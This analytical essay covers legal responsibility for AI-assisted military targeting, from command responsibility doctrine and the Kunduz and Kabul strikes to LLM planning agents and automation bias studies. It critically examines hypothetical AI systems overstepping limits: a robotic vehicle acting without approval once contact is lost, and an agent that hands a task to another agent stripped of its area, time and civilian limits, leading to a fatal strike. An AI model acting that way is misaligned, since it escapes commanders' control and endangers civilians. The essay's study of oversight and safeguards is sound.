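Soldiers often use "command responsibility" more broadly than lawyers do. Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the US Navy's version, in which a captain asleep in her cabin during a negligent collision still loses her command. An essay in The Cove applies the term to target recommendations made by AI and cites Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I as its basis. This is correct in the Navy's sense, but the two articles concern breaches by subordinates, and an AI's recommendation is not a breach.

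Command responsibility makes a superior legally liable for subordinates' crimes that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, distinguishes it from ordering a crime. Its *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* describes command responsibility as an indirect form of responsibility based on a failure to act.

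Under Article 87, commanders must prevent breaches by the people under them and, where necessary, suppress and report them. The ICRC's text of *Article 86* (1977) does not absolve superiors of responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they failed to take all feasible measures to stop it when they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen.

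Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if all of the following are true:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
- the commander knew of it or, in the circumstances, should have known;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for investigation;
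- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Civilian superiors are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. It is not enough that they should have known. According to the ICRC, international tribunals decide who counts as a superior by asking who had the actual ability to prevent and punish the crimes, rather than relying on formal rank alone. Commanders are responsible only for failing to take steps within their power, not for everything their troops do.

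The "had information" and "should have known" standards can lead to different verdicts. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about cyber weapons, cites the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. The Yugoslav tribunal's appeal judges rejected a negligence standard and required that information giving notice of offences was actually available to the superior. Knowing what a system could do wrong would not meet that standard. Article 28 is broader for military commanders, so a general who never asked about a warning sign is at greater legal risk at the ICC. Convictions are still hard to get. The court's first conviction of a commander under Article 28, that of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, was overturned on appeal in 2018.

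Software cannot count as a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. The ICC tries only natural persons, and a war crime requires a state of mind that a program labelling buildings does not have. A commander can switch a program off but cannot punish it or refer it for prosecution. Judges must construe the definition of a crime strictly and may not extend it by analogy, so they have little room to treat software as a subordinate. If a program picks the wrong building and everyone who relied on it was honestly mistaken, no subordinate has committed a crime, so the commander cannot be liable as a superior.

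The doctrine still applies to the people who use the program. Analysts who learn that the program is flagging family homes and keep nominating them as targets may be committing a crime, and a commander who hears of it and does nothing could be liable. A commander who finds out only afterwards must still have the matter investigated.

### Which rules bind whom

Britain and Australia are party to both treaties. Ukraine has long been party to the Protocol and joined the Rome Statute in 2025, with a seven-year opt-out for war crimes by its own nationals. China and Russia are party to the Protocol but not the Statute, and the United States and Israel are party to neither. The ICC can still try personnel from non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory.

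A state can join the Statute without adopting a matching national law. In an older count, the Case Matrix Network found that at least 16 of the ICC's 123 members at the time had adopted all or many of Article 28's requirements for military commanders. At least 50 other states had some provision for punishing commanders who fail to act.

Customary law fills part of the gap, since it binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined. The ICRC's study of customary law includes command responsibility for superiors who knew or had reason to know of war crimes. *Duty of commanders*, in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, explains that the duties apply in civil wars as well as wars between states, and to both official and unofficial commanders. In a 2009 brief to the ICC, Amnesty International argued that customary law holds superiors liable once they are on notice of crimes, but does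 not require them to seek out information.

In practice, American personnel answer under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which has no general offence of command responsibility, so prosecutors have to use ordinary offences such as murder, manslaughter and dereliction of duty. The United States applied a tougher standard to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom it executed in 1946 for failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines. In 1971 a court-martial tried an American officer, Captain Ernest Medina, over his company's killing of more than 100 Vietnamese civilians. The judge told the jury to decide whether Medina had actually known of the killings as they happened and done nothing, and the jury acquitted him.

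Under the Code, simple neglect can amount to dereliction of duty, and culpable negligence that kills someone can be involuntary manslaughter. An American officer could therefore face a manslaughter charge over a strike that was not a war crime. A reform that took effect in December 2023 moved the decision to prosecute murder and manslaughter from commanders to independent military prosecutors, but the chain of command still largely decides on lesser offences and administrative measures.

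### What the state owes

An armed force is an organ of the state, so international law treats its conduct as the state's own. As Malik and colleagues point out, this holds whether a person or a program executed the action. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

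Holding a state responsible requires showing that the strike broke a legal rule and finding a court that will hear the case, but it doesn't require proving that a particular officer meant to do wrong. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and immunity usually prevents bereaved families from suing a foreign government over combat. Governments often offer condolence payments instead, which lets them help without accepting that they owe the victims anything.

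### What a reasonable commander would have known

Whether a strike broke a rule usually depends on whether a reasonable commander in the same position, with the information reasonably available at the time, could have made the same decision. This is called the reasonable commander test.

The best-known early case concerned Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not come in the strength he feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948, judging the situation as it had appeared to him. Later courts paid more attention to how commanders used the facts they had. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the Yugoslav tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available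 information. Under that standard, a commander who ignored available information cannot rely on an honest belief as a defense.

The duty to take precautions also includes looking for information, and for an AI recommendation this should include information about the software. It is reasonable to expect commanders to know what the program is meant to detect, how often it fails in similar conditions, and how old its data are. They do not need to understand how the model works internally, just as few of them can explain the circuits in a radar. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into the February 2026 strike on an Iranian school would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. He added that commanders or their advisers have to know where the intelligence comes from.

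Time also affects what is feasible, so it matters who set the deadline. If headquarters chose a ninety-second limit for striking a building that would still be there in the morning, the force could feasibly have checked more, even if the officer at the screen could not. A fair inquiry would therefore examine the decision to set that limit as well as the decision to approve the strike.

A commander who fails the reasonable commander test can put the state in breach of its legal obligations and lose their career. The commander has committed a war crime only if they also had the required state of mind, which prosecutors may be unable to prove.

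### One warehouse, three failures

In the earlier warehouse example, the software lists the building on the edge of town as a rocket store, an analyst nominates it as a target, a commander approves the strike, and a gun crew destroys it. The warehouse turns out to have held flour, and the strike kills nine workers.

In one version, a software update shifted some labels by a few metres, so the program put the label "rocket store" on the building next to the real one. The update had passed proper tests, and nobody had noticed an earlier error. The analyst checked recent images, but both buildings were plain warehouses with lorries outside. A reasonable commander could have approved this strike, so there is no crime and probably no ground for discipline. Even the state's liability is uncertain. On one view, an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not breach the law, while on another,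 an attack on a civilian object breaches it whatever the attacker believed. The workers' families could not count on suing the software company either. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988, American law has protected military contractors from many claims over design defects if the government approved the specifications and the company disclosed the dangers it knew of.

Now suppose the commander had read a test report showing that, in built-up areas, one in five buildings the program labels as rocket stores is civilian. A drone could check each building in ten minutes, and the strikes are not urgent. The commander approves forty of them without the check, including the one on the warehouse. That is clearly unreasonable, because the commander knew why the check was needed and could easily have ordered it. The state has breached its duty to take precautions, and the commander could be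 charged with dereliction or manslaughter.

A war crimes charge is harder to prove. If the errors are independent, about eight of the forty buildings will be civilian, and the chance that all forty are rocket stores is roughly 1 in 7,500. The commander can therefore be practically certain of hitting civilian buildings, even though any single building is more likely than not to be a rocket store. At the ICC, the prosecution would need to persuade the judges to treat the forty approvals as a single act, because the commander's knowledge about each building separately would probably fall short of what the court requires. The Yugoslav tribunal's recklessness standard would fit this case better. If a subordinate had approved the forty and a superior who had read the same report let the approvals continue, the superior could also be liable under command responsibility, but only if the subordinate's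 conduct was itself a crime.

In the last version, the database is out of date. It correctly recorded the warehouse as an army store six years ago, but the army has since moved out, and last month's satellite images show a flour company's sign on the roof. The analyst assumed that the database was current, the database office assumed that analysts checked the images, and the commander assumed that both had done their jobs. Nobody had the knowledge needed for a war crime, and each can argue that relying on the others was reasonable. But the force had the images and could feasibly have checked them, so the strongest claim is against the state. Discipline depends on whether anyone had a clear duty to compare the database with the images. If nobody did, the fault lies with whoever designed the process, and an inquiry that begins with the gun crew may never reach that person.

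### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan show how investigators applied these rules before AI was at issue. Both drew worldwide attention, so the pressure to punish someone was unusually strong. Two cases can't show how often mistaken strikes lead to prosecution.

On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew was looking for a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away, and the hospital roughly matched its description. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, MSF had given the coordinates to American officials, who correctly entered them in the no-strike database, but the crew did not have ready access to it. The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m., and MSF staff began calling American officials at 2:19. Their messages passed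 through several levels of command before the ground commander stopped the attack at 2:38. MSF later put the death toll at 42.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but he did not find that they had committed a war crime. US Central Command (CENTCOM 2016) explained that the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts", and that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. This definition is close to the ICC's approach but leaves little room for treating reckless acts as war crimes.

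The investigation identified 16 people, including a general officer, for possible discipline. The measures included removal from command, reprimands, formal counselling and retraining, and boards to re-examine the flight certification of three aircrew. There were no courts-martial, RFE/RL reported. CENTCOM said the senior commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed. It added that a reprimand can seriously damage an officer's career. MSF called the punishments "out of proportion" to the destruction and deaths, according to BuzzFeed News' *No Criminal Charges For U.S. Military Members In Deadly Afghanistan Hospital Bombing*. The United States made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

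No one was disciplined for the Kabul strike. On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at the city's airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, a US drone crew fired on a car that they had followed for about eight hours and took for an imminent threat. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based aid group. The strike killed him, two other men and seven children.

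Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath about the Kabul airstrike, including 22 who were directly involved. The Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) gives his findings. He found "no violation of law, including the Law of War", and attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. A child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

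Said left any further accountability to commanders. The two generals responsible recommended changes to procedure, which Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved. The Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, confirmed in December that the generals' recommendations neither called for punishing anyone nor advised against it. Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised the outcome and accused the Pentagon of repeatedly failing to respond to civilian harm.

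The different legal findings matter for AI. In Kunduz, the information that would have saved the hospital was in an American database, while in Kabul, analysts misread ambiguous evidence. AI could help with both problems, by automatically checking a target against the no-strike list or by spotting a child on a screen. But it could also present an analyst's mistaken interpretation as a confident score. People who relied on that score would have the same defence as the Kabul crew, that they honestly believed what the evidence seemed to show.

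### Does AI create a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control how it will behave. If a machine keeps learning in use, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it does, in which case blaming them for it would be unjust.

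Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned that the system could choose unexpectedly, or the commander, who sent it out but did not choose the target, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each such death, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

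The usual reply is that people still decide to build, review, field and authorise the system. Filler argues that any gap in responsibility comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in the technology. He notes that weapons have never needed intentions, because the law concerns the intent of the people who use them. In his view, if commanders cannot reliably understand how a system will behave in a given setting, using it there is already a failure of responsibility. He compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to firing on an unverified report.

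Filler's reply works well for the commander who ignored the one-in-five error rate, because that was an identifiable decision and there is good reason to condemn it. It is less convincing for the hidden fault. The officials who fielded that software also made a decision, but after proper testing it may have been a good one, and their responsibility for accepting a risk does not make them guilty of nine deaths. Matthias is right that this leaves a gap in responsibility for the deaths, but criminal law also leaves such a gap when people make honest mistakes, as in Kunduz.

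Sparrow's argument fits autonomous weapons better than decision support, where a person still approves the target. The argument is stronger if that approval becomes a formality, because the commander then nominally makes the decision but has little influence over it. Malik and colleagues describe a related problem with autonomous cyber weapons. The authorisation may come long before the attack, and the system may act too fast for a warning to reach the commander before the harm occurs.

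That difficulty is greater for the first wrong strike than for later ones. The same software fault can recur across hundreds of targets, and an investigation of the first error gives commanders information they did not have before. The legal gap narrows if a force examines its mistakes and passes on the results. If it does neither, its commanders can remain unaware of the fault. The ICC's "should have known" standard makes ignorance a risky defence for military commanders, but only if a subordinate has committed a crime.

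In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, compared the human operator of such a system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In a targeting cell, the operator could be the analyst who clicked "nominate" or the officer who had ninety seconds to decide. Filler shares Elish's concern about misplaced blame and warns that senior leaders can plead ignorance while their subordinates are held accountable.

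Elish's worry applies most strongly to military discipline, where carelessness is enough for punishment and superiors often choose who answers for it. Criminal law gives an operator more protection because it requires proof of what that person knew or intended. The two Afghan cases support her only in part, since the Kunduz list included a general officer and nobody took the blame after Kabul. The danger grows if a force buys software that its operators cannot question and keeps rules that make them responsible for every output.

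In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could cause a serious violation of humanitarian law without anyone having the intent or recklessness needed for a war crime. She proposed making states liable for such violations under an approach borrowed from tort law, the part of civil law under which a person who causes harm may have to pay for it without having committed a crime. Liability would be strict, meaning that victims would not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

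This would help the flour workers' families most in the cases of the hidden fault and the old data, where the search for a guilty individual is likely to fail. It would also give governments a financial reason to test software and update databases. But states would have to accept both the liability and a body that could enforce it, and the governments with the most advanced weapons have the least reason to agree. The families could also be paid without learning who approved the strike or why.

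If automatic payment were extended to decision support but applied only when AI had contributed to a strike, a government's lawyers would have a strong incentive to argue that the analyst would have picked the same building anyway. Making governments liable for every mistaken strike, whatever tools the staff had used, would avoid that dispute, but it would cost them far more, so they would be even less likely to accept it.

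## Can a commander delegate to a machine as to a subordinate?

Software cannot legally be a commander's subordinate, but a commander might still be able to give it orders as if it were one. Armies have long had a method for directing people they cannot watch, and in 2026 researchers, mostly at Australian universities, proposed extending it to machines. That year the Pentagon also began building a network of AI agents to help commanders plan and choose targets.

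### Delegation between people

Commanders delegate to subordinates through mission command, stating the purpose and limits of a task and leaving its execution to them. The US Army defines it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation" (quoted in Pfaff, 2026, *Fighting with Data*). The idea began in the Prussian army about 150 years ago. NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the armies that profess it practise it in quite different ways.

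Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to keep rocket trucks off a valley road until dawn, so they cannot fire on a port, and to stay out of the village beside the road. The captain doesn't specify where to position each soldier. Australian doctrine summarises such an order as "what not how". It also makes the commander responsible for making sure everyone understands the problem. The lieutenant therefore repeats the order in their own words before leaving, and reports when something changes.

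If the trucks take a farm track instead of the road, the lieutenant should move the ambush without waiting for permission, because the purpose has not changed. Australian doctrine calls this disciplined initiative and treats it as a duty. But the lieutenant may not follow the trucks into the village, whatever the purpose.

The captain has handed over some authority but keeps all of the responsibility. If the ambush goes wrong, the captain answers for the order and for choosing and supervising the lieutenant, and the lieutenant answers for what happened on the road. Delegation between people therefore makes a second person responsible without releasing the first.

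### The same order given to a machine

The captain could instead send an autonomous drone over the valley or give the task to a planning agent that assigns work to drones, radars and guns. The same order does not work equally well for both.

An autonomous drone can apply some limits, such as a map boundary or a stop time, more consistently than a tired platoon can. It is much less able to judge whether an attack still serves its purpose. Suppose the order is to destroy trucks carrying rockets that threaten a port, but the enemy has unloaded the rockets and filled the trucks with wounded soldiers. A lieutenant who sees this knows that an attack would no longer protect the port and would be unlawful. The drone can only check whether the target matches a description of a truck. Its initiative is limited to choosing among actions its designers provided, and it can report back only while its radio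 link works.

A planning agent built on a large language model can take the purpose of an order in plain language and revise its plan when trucks change route. The limits a commander sets are less secure, because the model may have to interpret them. "Stay out of the village" leaves open whether a farm 300 metres beyond the last house counts. A lieutenant could get this wrong too, but a captain can check the lieutenant's understanding beforehand and rely on their years of common training. An agent can also restate an order fluently, but this doesn't prove that it will plan as the captain expects.

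Commanders usually judge whether to trust a subordinate by their record, and Pfaff explains why this works poorly for machine-made plans. If a program identifies a tank, a person can check the image. Nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work, and the result proves little afterwards, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may rest on a coincidence in the data. He cites a program that appeared to distinguish huskies from wolves but was detecting snow in the background. A commander could therefore have good test results for the drone's detector but only weak grounds for trusting the agent that sends the drone out.

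A machine cannot answer for what it does, so a commander who delegates to one gives up authority without gaining a second responsible person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that Australian policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI. Accountability cannot pass to a technology, and the force must document every delegation.

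### The proposal for "meaningful human command"

Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine is not a human subordinate, but they argue that commanding it is a better model than controlling it. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. An operator who has to watch a machine continuously needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam or attack. Waiting for the operator also loses much of the speed the force wanted from the machine.

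They also argue that armed forces assign responsibility through authority and orders, and that the person at the controls is seldom the only one who answers for the outcome. Like Filler, they reject the idea that autonomy creates a responsibility gap. They want commanders to set the machine's purpose and limits under existing doctrine, and to answer for the outcome as they already do with people. Another researcher, S. K. Devitt, had introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for instructions written in advance, modeled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

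Hepworth and colleagues update R. J. Bunker's 2020 assessment of whether six principles of mission command can apply to machines. They conclude that mutual trust cannot, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't trust the commander. A machine can share understanding only by having a working model of the mission and its constraints, and it can take initiative only within set bounds. Bunker gave mixed answers on whether machines could follow a commander's intent and mission orders. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that they can do both, and agree with him that machines can manage accepted risk.

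Their evidence for the more favourable answers is a story they wrote about a robotic vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent and needs no approval. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message doesn't get through at first, so it takes the detour without approval, and the commander approves once the message arrives. They present the vehicle's behaviour as the initiative a good human subordinate would show.

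The decision was probably right for an ambulance, since waiting beside a tree would have been worse for the casualty. But the vehicle gained freedom because it had lost contact, which the proposal describes as a failsafe. If an armed machine worked the same way, its limits would loosen just when nobody could stop it, and an enemy could cause this with a jammer. Approval afterwards cannot undo an attack. The proposal would be safer if it separated limits that a machine may bend, such as travel time, from limits on force that it may never bend. The proposal calls for legal and ethical guardrails, but the story never tests one.

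The proposal also makes it less clear who has to explain a failure. The commander would keep ultimate authority, but the proposal would also hold the military unit as a whole accountable. An individual member would still have to explain why the unit approved an attack.

The paper itself acknowledges several of the weaknesses. Researchers measure only the human side of shared understanding, mostly with questionnaires, and nobody has yet defined or measured the machine's side. The paper also describes a hypothetical supply robot that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a programming quirk, which soldiers could easily mistake for loyalty. Yet the paper proposes giving robots the equivalent of a rank to show what each is fit to do, which could encourage the same mistake.

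### Agents that interpret the order

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, according to the announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026). MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists military decision-making and "predictive targeting" as the first uses, while the CDAO describes a wider scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The network builds on command software from Palantir, the company behind Maven, and on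 Lumbra's technology for coordinating agents, according to the Potomac Officers Club, which runs industry events.

Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's statement that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets, and notes concerns about how the military will govern such agents. But when an agent offers a commander three buildings as targets, it has already narrowed the commander's choice by leaving out all the others.

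Other parts of the American military are adopting agents too. All three million Pentagon personnel can now build agents for multi-step tasks and share them with their teams, according to the department's *Launch of Agent Designer*. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made of agents. In January the Pentagon launched a $100 million competition for software that would let people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities, which is close to the form of a mission order.

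Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that agents built on language models cannot simply carry out such an order, because they take over part of the commander's work. Older software for combining sensor data requests human input at thresholds set by its designers. In an agent, the language model determines when the evidence is sufficient and when to request input. It also divides the commander's goal into smaller ones and reorders them as the situation changes. The agent keeps a memory of earlier cases, which can affect these decisions. For example, if tree shade once altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, the agent might later accept a less confident match in the shade, or send another sensor, without consulting the operator. Even if programmers write a rule about when to request input, the model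 may interpret that rule.

Davidovic sets a modest minimum requirement that human judgment be part of the explanation for why the force struck one target and not another. That explanation often lies in the evidence someone selected. She compares the officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor who signs charges against an innocent person because a police officer withheld the alibi.

She considers the reply that people exercise their judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. She thinks that judgment is too remote from an outcome that depends on goals and memories the agent formed later. Continuous human supervision would not solve the problem either, because no person could follow that much processing without another AI tool, which would also have to interpret what it monitored.

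The prosecutor analogy is persuasive, but it proves less than she claims. Commanders have always worked from evidence others selected, and the analysts who prepare a target folder also leave things out. The difference is that a commander can ask an analyst what they left out, and an investigator can question that analyst later. If an agent kept a usable record of the evidence it discarded, the loss of human judgment would be smaller.

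Davidovic also argues from what agents can do rather than studying agents in use. She says it is unclear how far such uses have gone in practice. She models her account mainly on Lattice, Anduril's command system, but found no public evidence that it runs on such agents. She limits her conclusion to certain uses in lethal operations, mainly combining data and managing the battle. Because she thinks a ban on those uses is unrealistic, she recommends better testing and safeguards that the language model cannot reinterpret.

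Hepworth and colleagues want machines that can interpret a commander's intent, while Davidovic thinks this ability removes the commander from the decision. They are partly talking about different tasks. A vehicle that steers around a tree doesn't affect the commander's main judgments, but an agent that decides which reports the commander sees can influence them.

### Permission given in advance

Commanders delegated the decision to fire to machines long before language models existed. A crew that switches a Patriot or Aegis air defence system to automatic approves a type of engagement in advance and lets the machine decide on each one.

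This was tolerable mainly because of the setting. The target class can be very narrow, since no airliner has the speed and path of an incoming ballistic missile. The crew knows the airspace around its ship or base and can warn friendly aircraft to stay away. The automatic mode is needed only while the threat lasts, and the crew can watch and stop it. The ship or base could also be hit if the crew had to wait for separate approval of each shot. The exemption for supervised defences in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 reflects these conditions.

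Even these systems made fatal mistakes when friendly aircraft and enemy missiles were in the same airspace. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three aircrew. Weaknesses in the battery crews' training contributed. A drone patrol over a valley meets the conditions less well because a rocket truck can look much like a timber lorry, farmers live in the area, and the patrol lasts for hours.

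### An order for a patrol

Suppose Colonel Marsh wants armed drones to stop rocket trucks in a valley. She gives the drones permission in advance, but tries to recreate the conditions that made automatic air defence acceptable. The terms and numbers in this example are invented.

| Term | Colonel Marsh's order | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A marked box 6 km by 4 km, excluding the village | Attacks outside the box | An attack outside it if false navigation signals mislead the drone |
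| Time | 02:00 to 05:00 | Attacks by a drone that nobody recalled | An attack after a ceasefire at 03:30, if no one passes on the news |
| Target class | One model of rocket truck, while moving | Deliberate attacks on people, cars or buildings | An attack on a timber lorry that the detector labels as a rocket truck |
| Civilian presence | No attack if sensors show a person outside the truck, another vehicle or a house within 150 metres, or if the view is unclear | Attacks near civilians whom the sensors detect | Harm to people the sensors miss, including passengers in the truck |
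| Loss of contact | No new attacks after 60 seconds without a link; return to base | Hours of attacks that nobody can call off | An attack in the first minute, or jamming that ends the patrol |
| Authoriser | Colonel Marsh, with her signature and the time | A dispute over who approved the patrol | A fault she had no reasonable way to discover |

By setting the civilian limit at zero, the colonel weighs civilian harm against military advantage herself before launch, and the drone only has to detect whether civilians are nearby. She will lose some lawful targets this way. The limit also depends on the sensors, so she needs to know their error rate before she signs. If they miss nearby civilians one time in twenty, and civilians are near four of the trucks the patrol finds, the chance of at least one attack going ahead with civilians nearby is about 19 percent, assuming independent errors.

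Under her rule for lost contact, the drones lose freedom when the link fails, whereas the robotic ambulance gains it, so the enemy can end the patrol with a jammer. She could instead let the drones keep attacking inside the box for ten more minutes, which would protect the port better but expose anyone in the valley to attacks that nobody could call off. Either choice could be reasonable, and the order records which one she made.

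The drones also have to stay within the terms. Blycha and colleagues propose pairing each paragraph of a mission order with a fixed rule that states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. In their fictional example, hardware inside a mountain rescue drone checks each manoeuvre against the rules, with or without a radio link, and the drone's authority ends at the limits of the plan. This would supply the safeguard Davidovic recommends, because no language model could change the village boundary. However, Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own design. They leave its use in lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and list testing in practice as an open question.

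Fixed rules also depend on the data they receive. If the detector mislabels a timber lorry as a rocket truck, the rule allows the attack.

### When one agent passes the task to another

Suppose Colonel Marsh gives her order to a planning agent that manages the patrol. At 04:00 one of her drones has to return with a low battery. To keep the valley covered, the agent sends a request to a second agent, which manages a neighbouring unit's drones, to stop any rocket trucks near the valley. The request omits the box, the closing time and the civilian limit. The second agent assigns a drone that has standing permission to attack any military vehicle. Ten minutes later, the drone destroys an army lorry beside a farmhouse two kilometres outside the box and kills a family.

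Colonel Marsh's own drones stayed within her order. The drone that fired belonged to a neighbouring commander and never received that order. Marsh can say that she did not authorise an attack there, and the neighbouring commander can say that he did not know his drone had joined her patrol. An investigator can identify both officers without finding that either of them decided on the attack.

The colonel could have prevented this with one more line, allowing the agent to ask other units for information but not to pass on authority to attack. Blycha and colleagues suggest a more general version, in which each new agent would receive a credential linked to the agent that created it and, through that agent, to the commander. Authority could only narrow at each step, and cancelling the original credential would cancel all those below it. An agent could not approve a request from a copy it had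 made of itself. A growing group of agents could send a commander more questions than one person can read, so the scheme would limit how fast questions arrive and restrict what the group may do until the commander catches up. The scheme would work only for machines that use it, and an ally's drones or older equipment might not.

Credentials control who may attack, but they don't ensure that the information behind an attack is right. Even if the second agent is only allowed to observe, it could report "rocket truck confirmed, no civilians nearby" about a timber lorry inside the box. Colonel Marsh's agent would then pass the report to one of her own drones, which would attack at 04:30 with valid authority and without breaking any fixed rule. She could require the attacking drone to confirm the target with its own sensors. This would help if those sensors worked differently from the ones that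 produced the report, but two drones with the same detector would tend to make the same mistake.

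## When is a human approval a real decision?

Suppose Colonel Marsh requires an officer to confirm each target before her drones attack. The false report about the timber lorry appears on the officer's screen, and the officer presses "approve". The officer could not have detected the error from the report, so the approval records who authorised the attack without making it any less likely to be a mistake.

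An approval works as a check only if the approver is more likely to refuse a wrong recommendation than a right one. An officer who approves everything fails this test. So does one who refuses a random tenth of recommendations, although that refusal rate might look like evidence of careful review.

### What the approver needs

The officer needs time to examine evidence, some of which must be independent of the program. A live image from another aircraft would help, but a second window showing the same detector's label would not. The Cove proposes a script for legal officers that begins by asking whether the target is lawful "on the verification we hold, independent of the AI".

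The officer must also be able to read the evidence, which means knowing what a rocket truck looks like from above and which vehicles the program tends to misidentify as one. The European Union's AI Act does not cover military systems, but it sets a similar standard for civilian ones. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) notes that the Act calls for overseers to have the necessary skills, training and authority.

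In a targeting cell, an approver's authority has to include the power to refuse a lawful target. According to an essay in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, the legal adviser in British targeting considers whether the force could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. The essay's hypothetical example is an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks. An approver who may check only the law cannot raise those talks as a reason not to strike.

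Finally, officers must be able to refuse without penalty or extra work. The Cove's essay reminds them, "You can say no." They can, but few will refuse often if their superiors count approvals per shift, or if approving takes one click and refusing requires a page of explanation.

### Wrong advice in the laboratory

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

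An earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

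People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and these figures don't measure automation bias directly.

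Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether the adviser was human made little difference to them.

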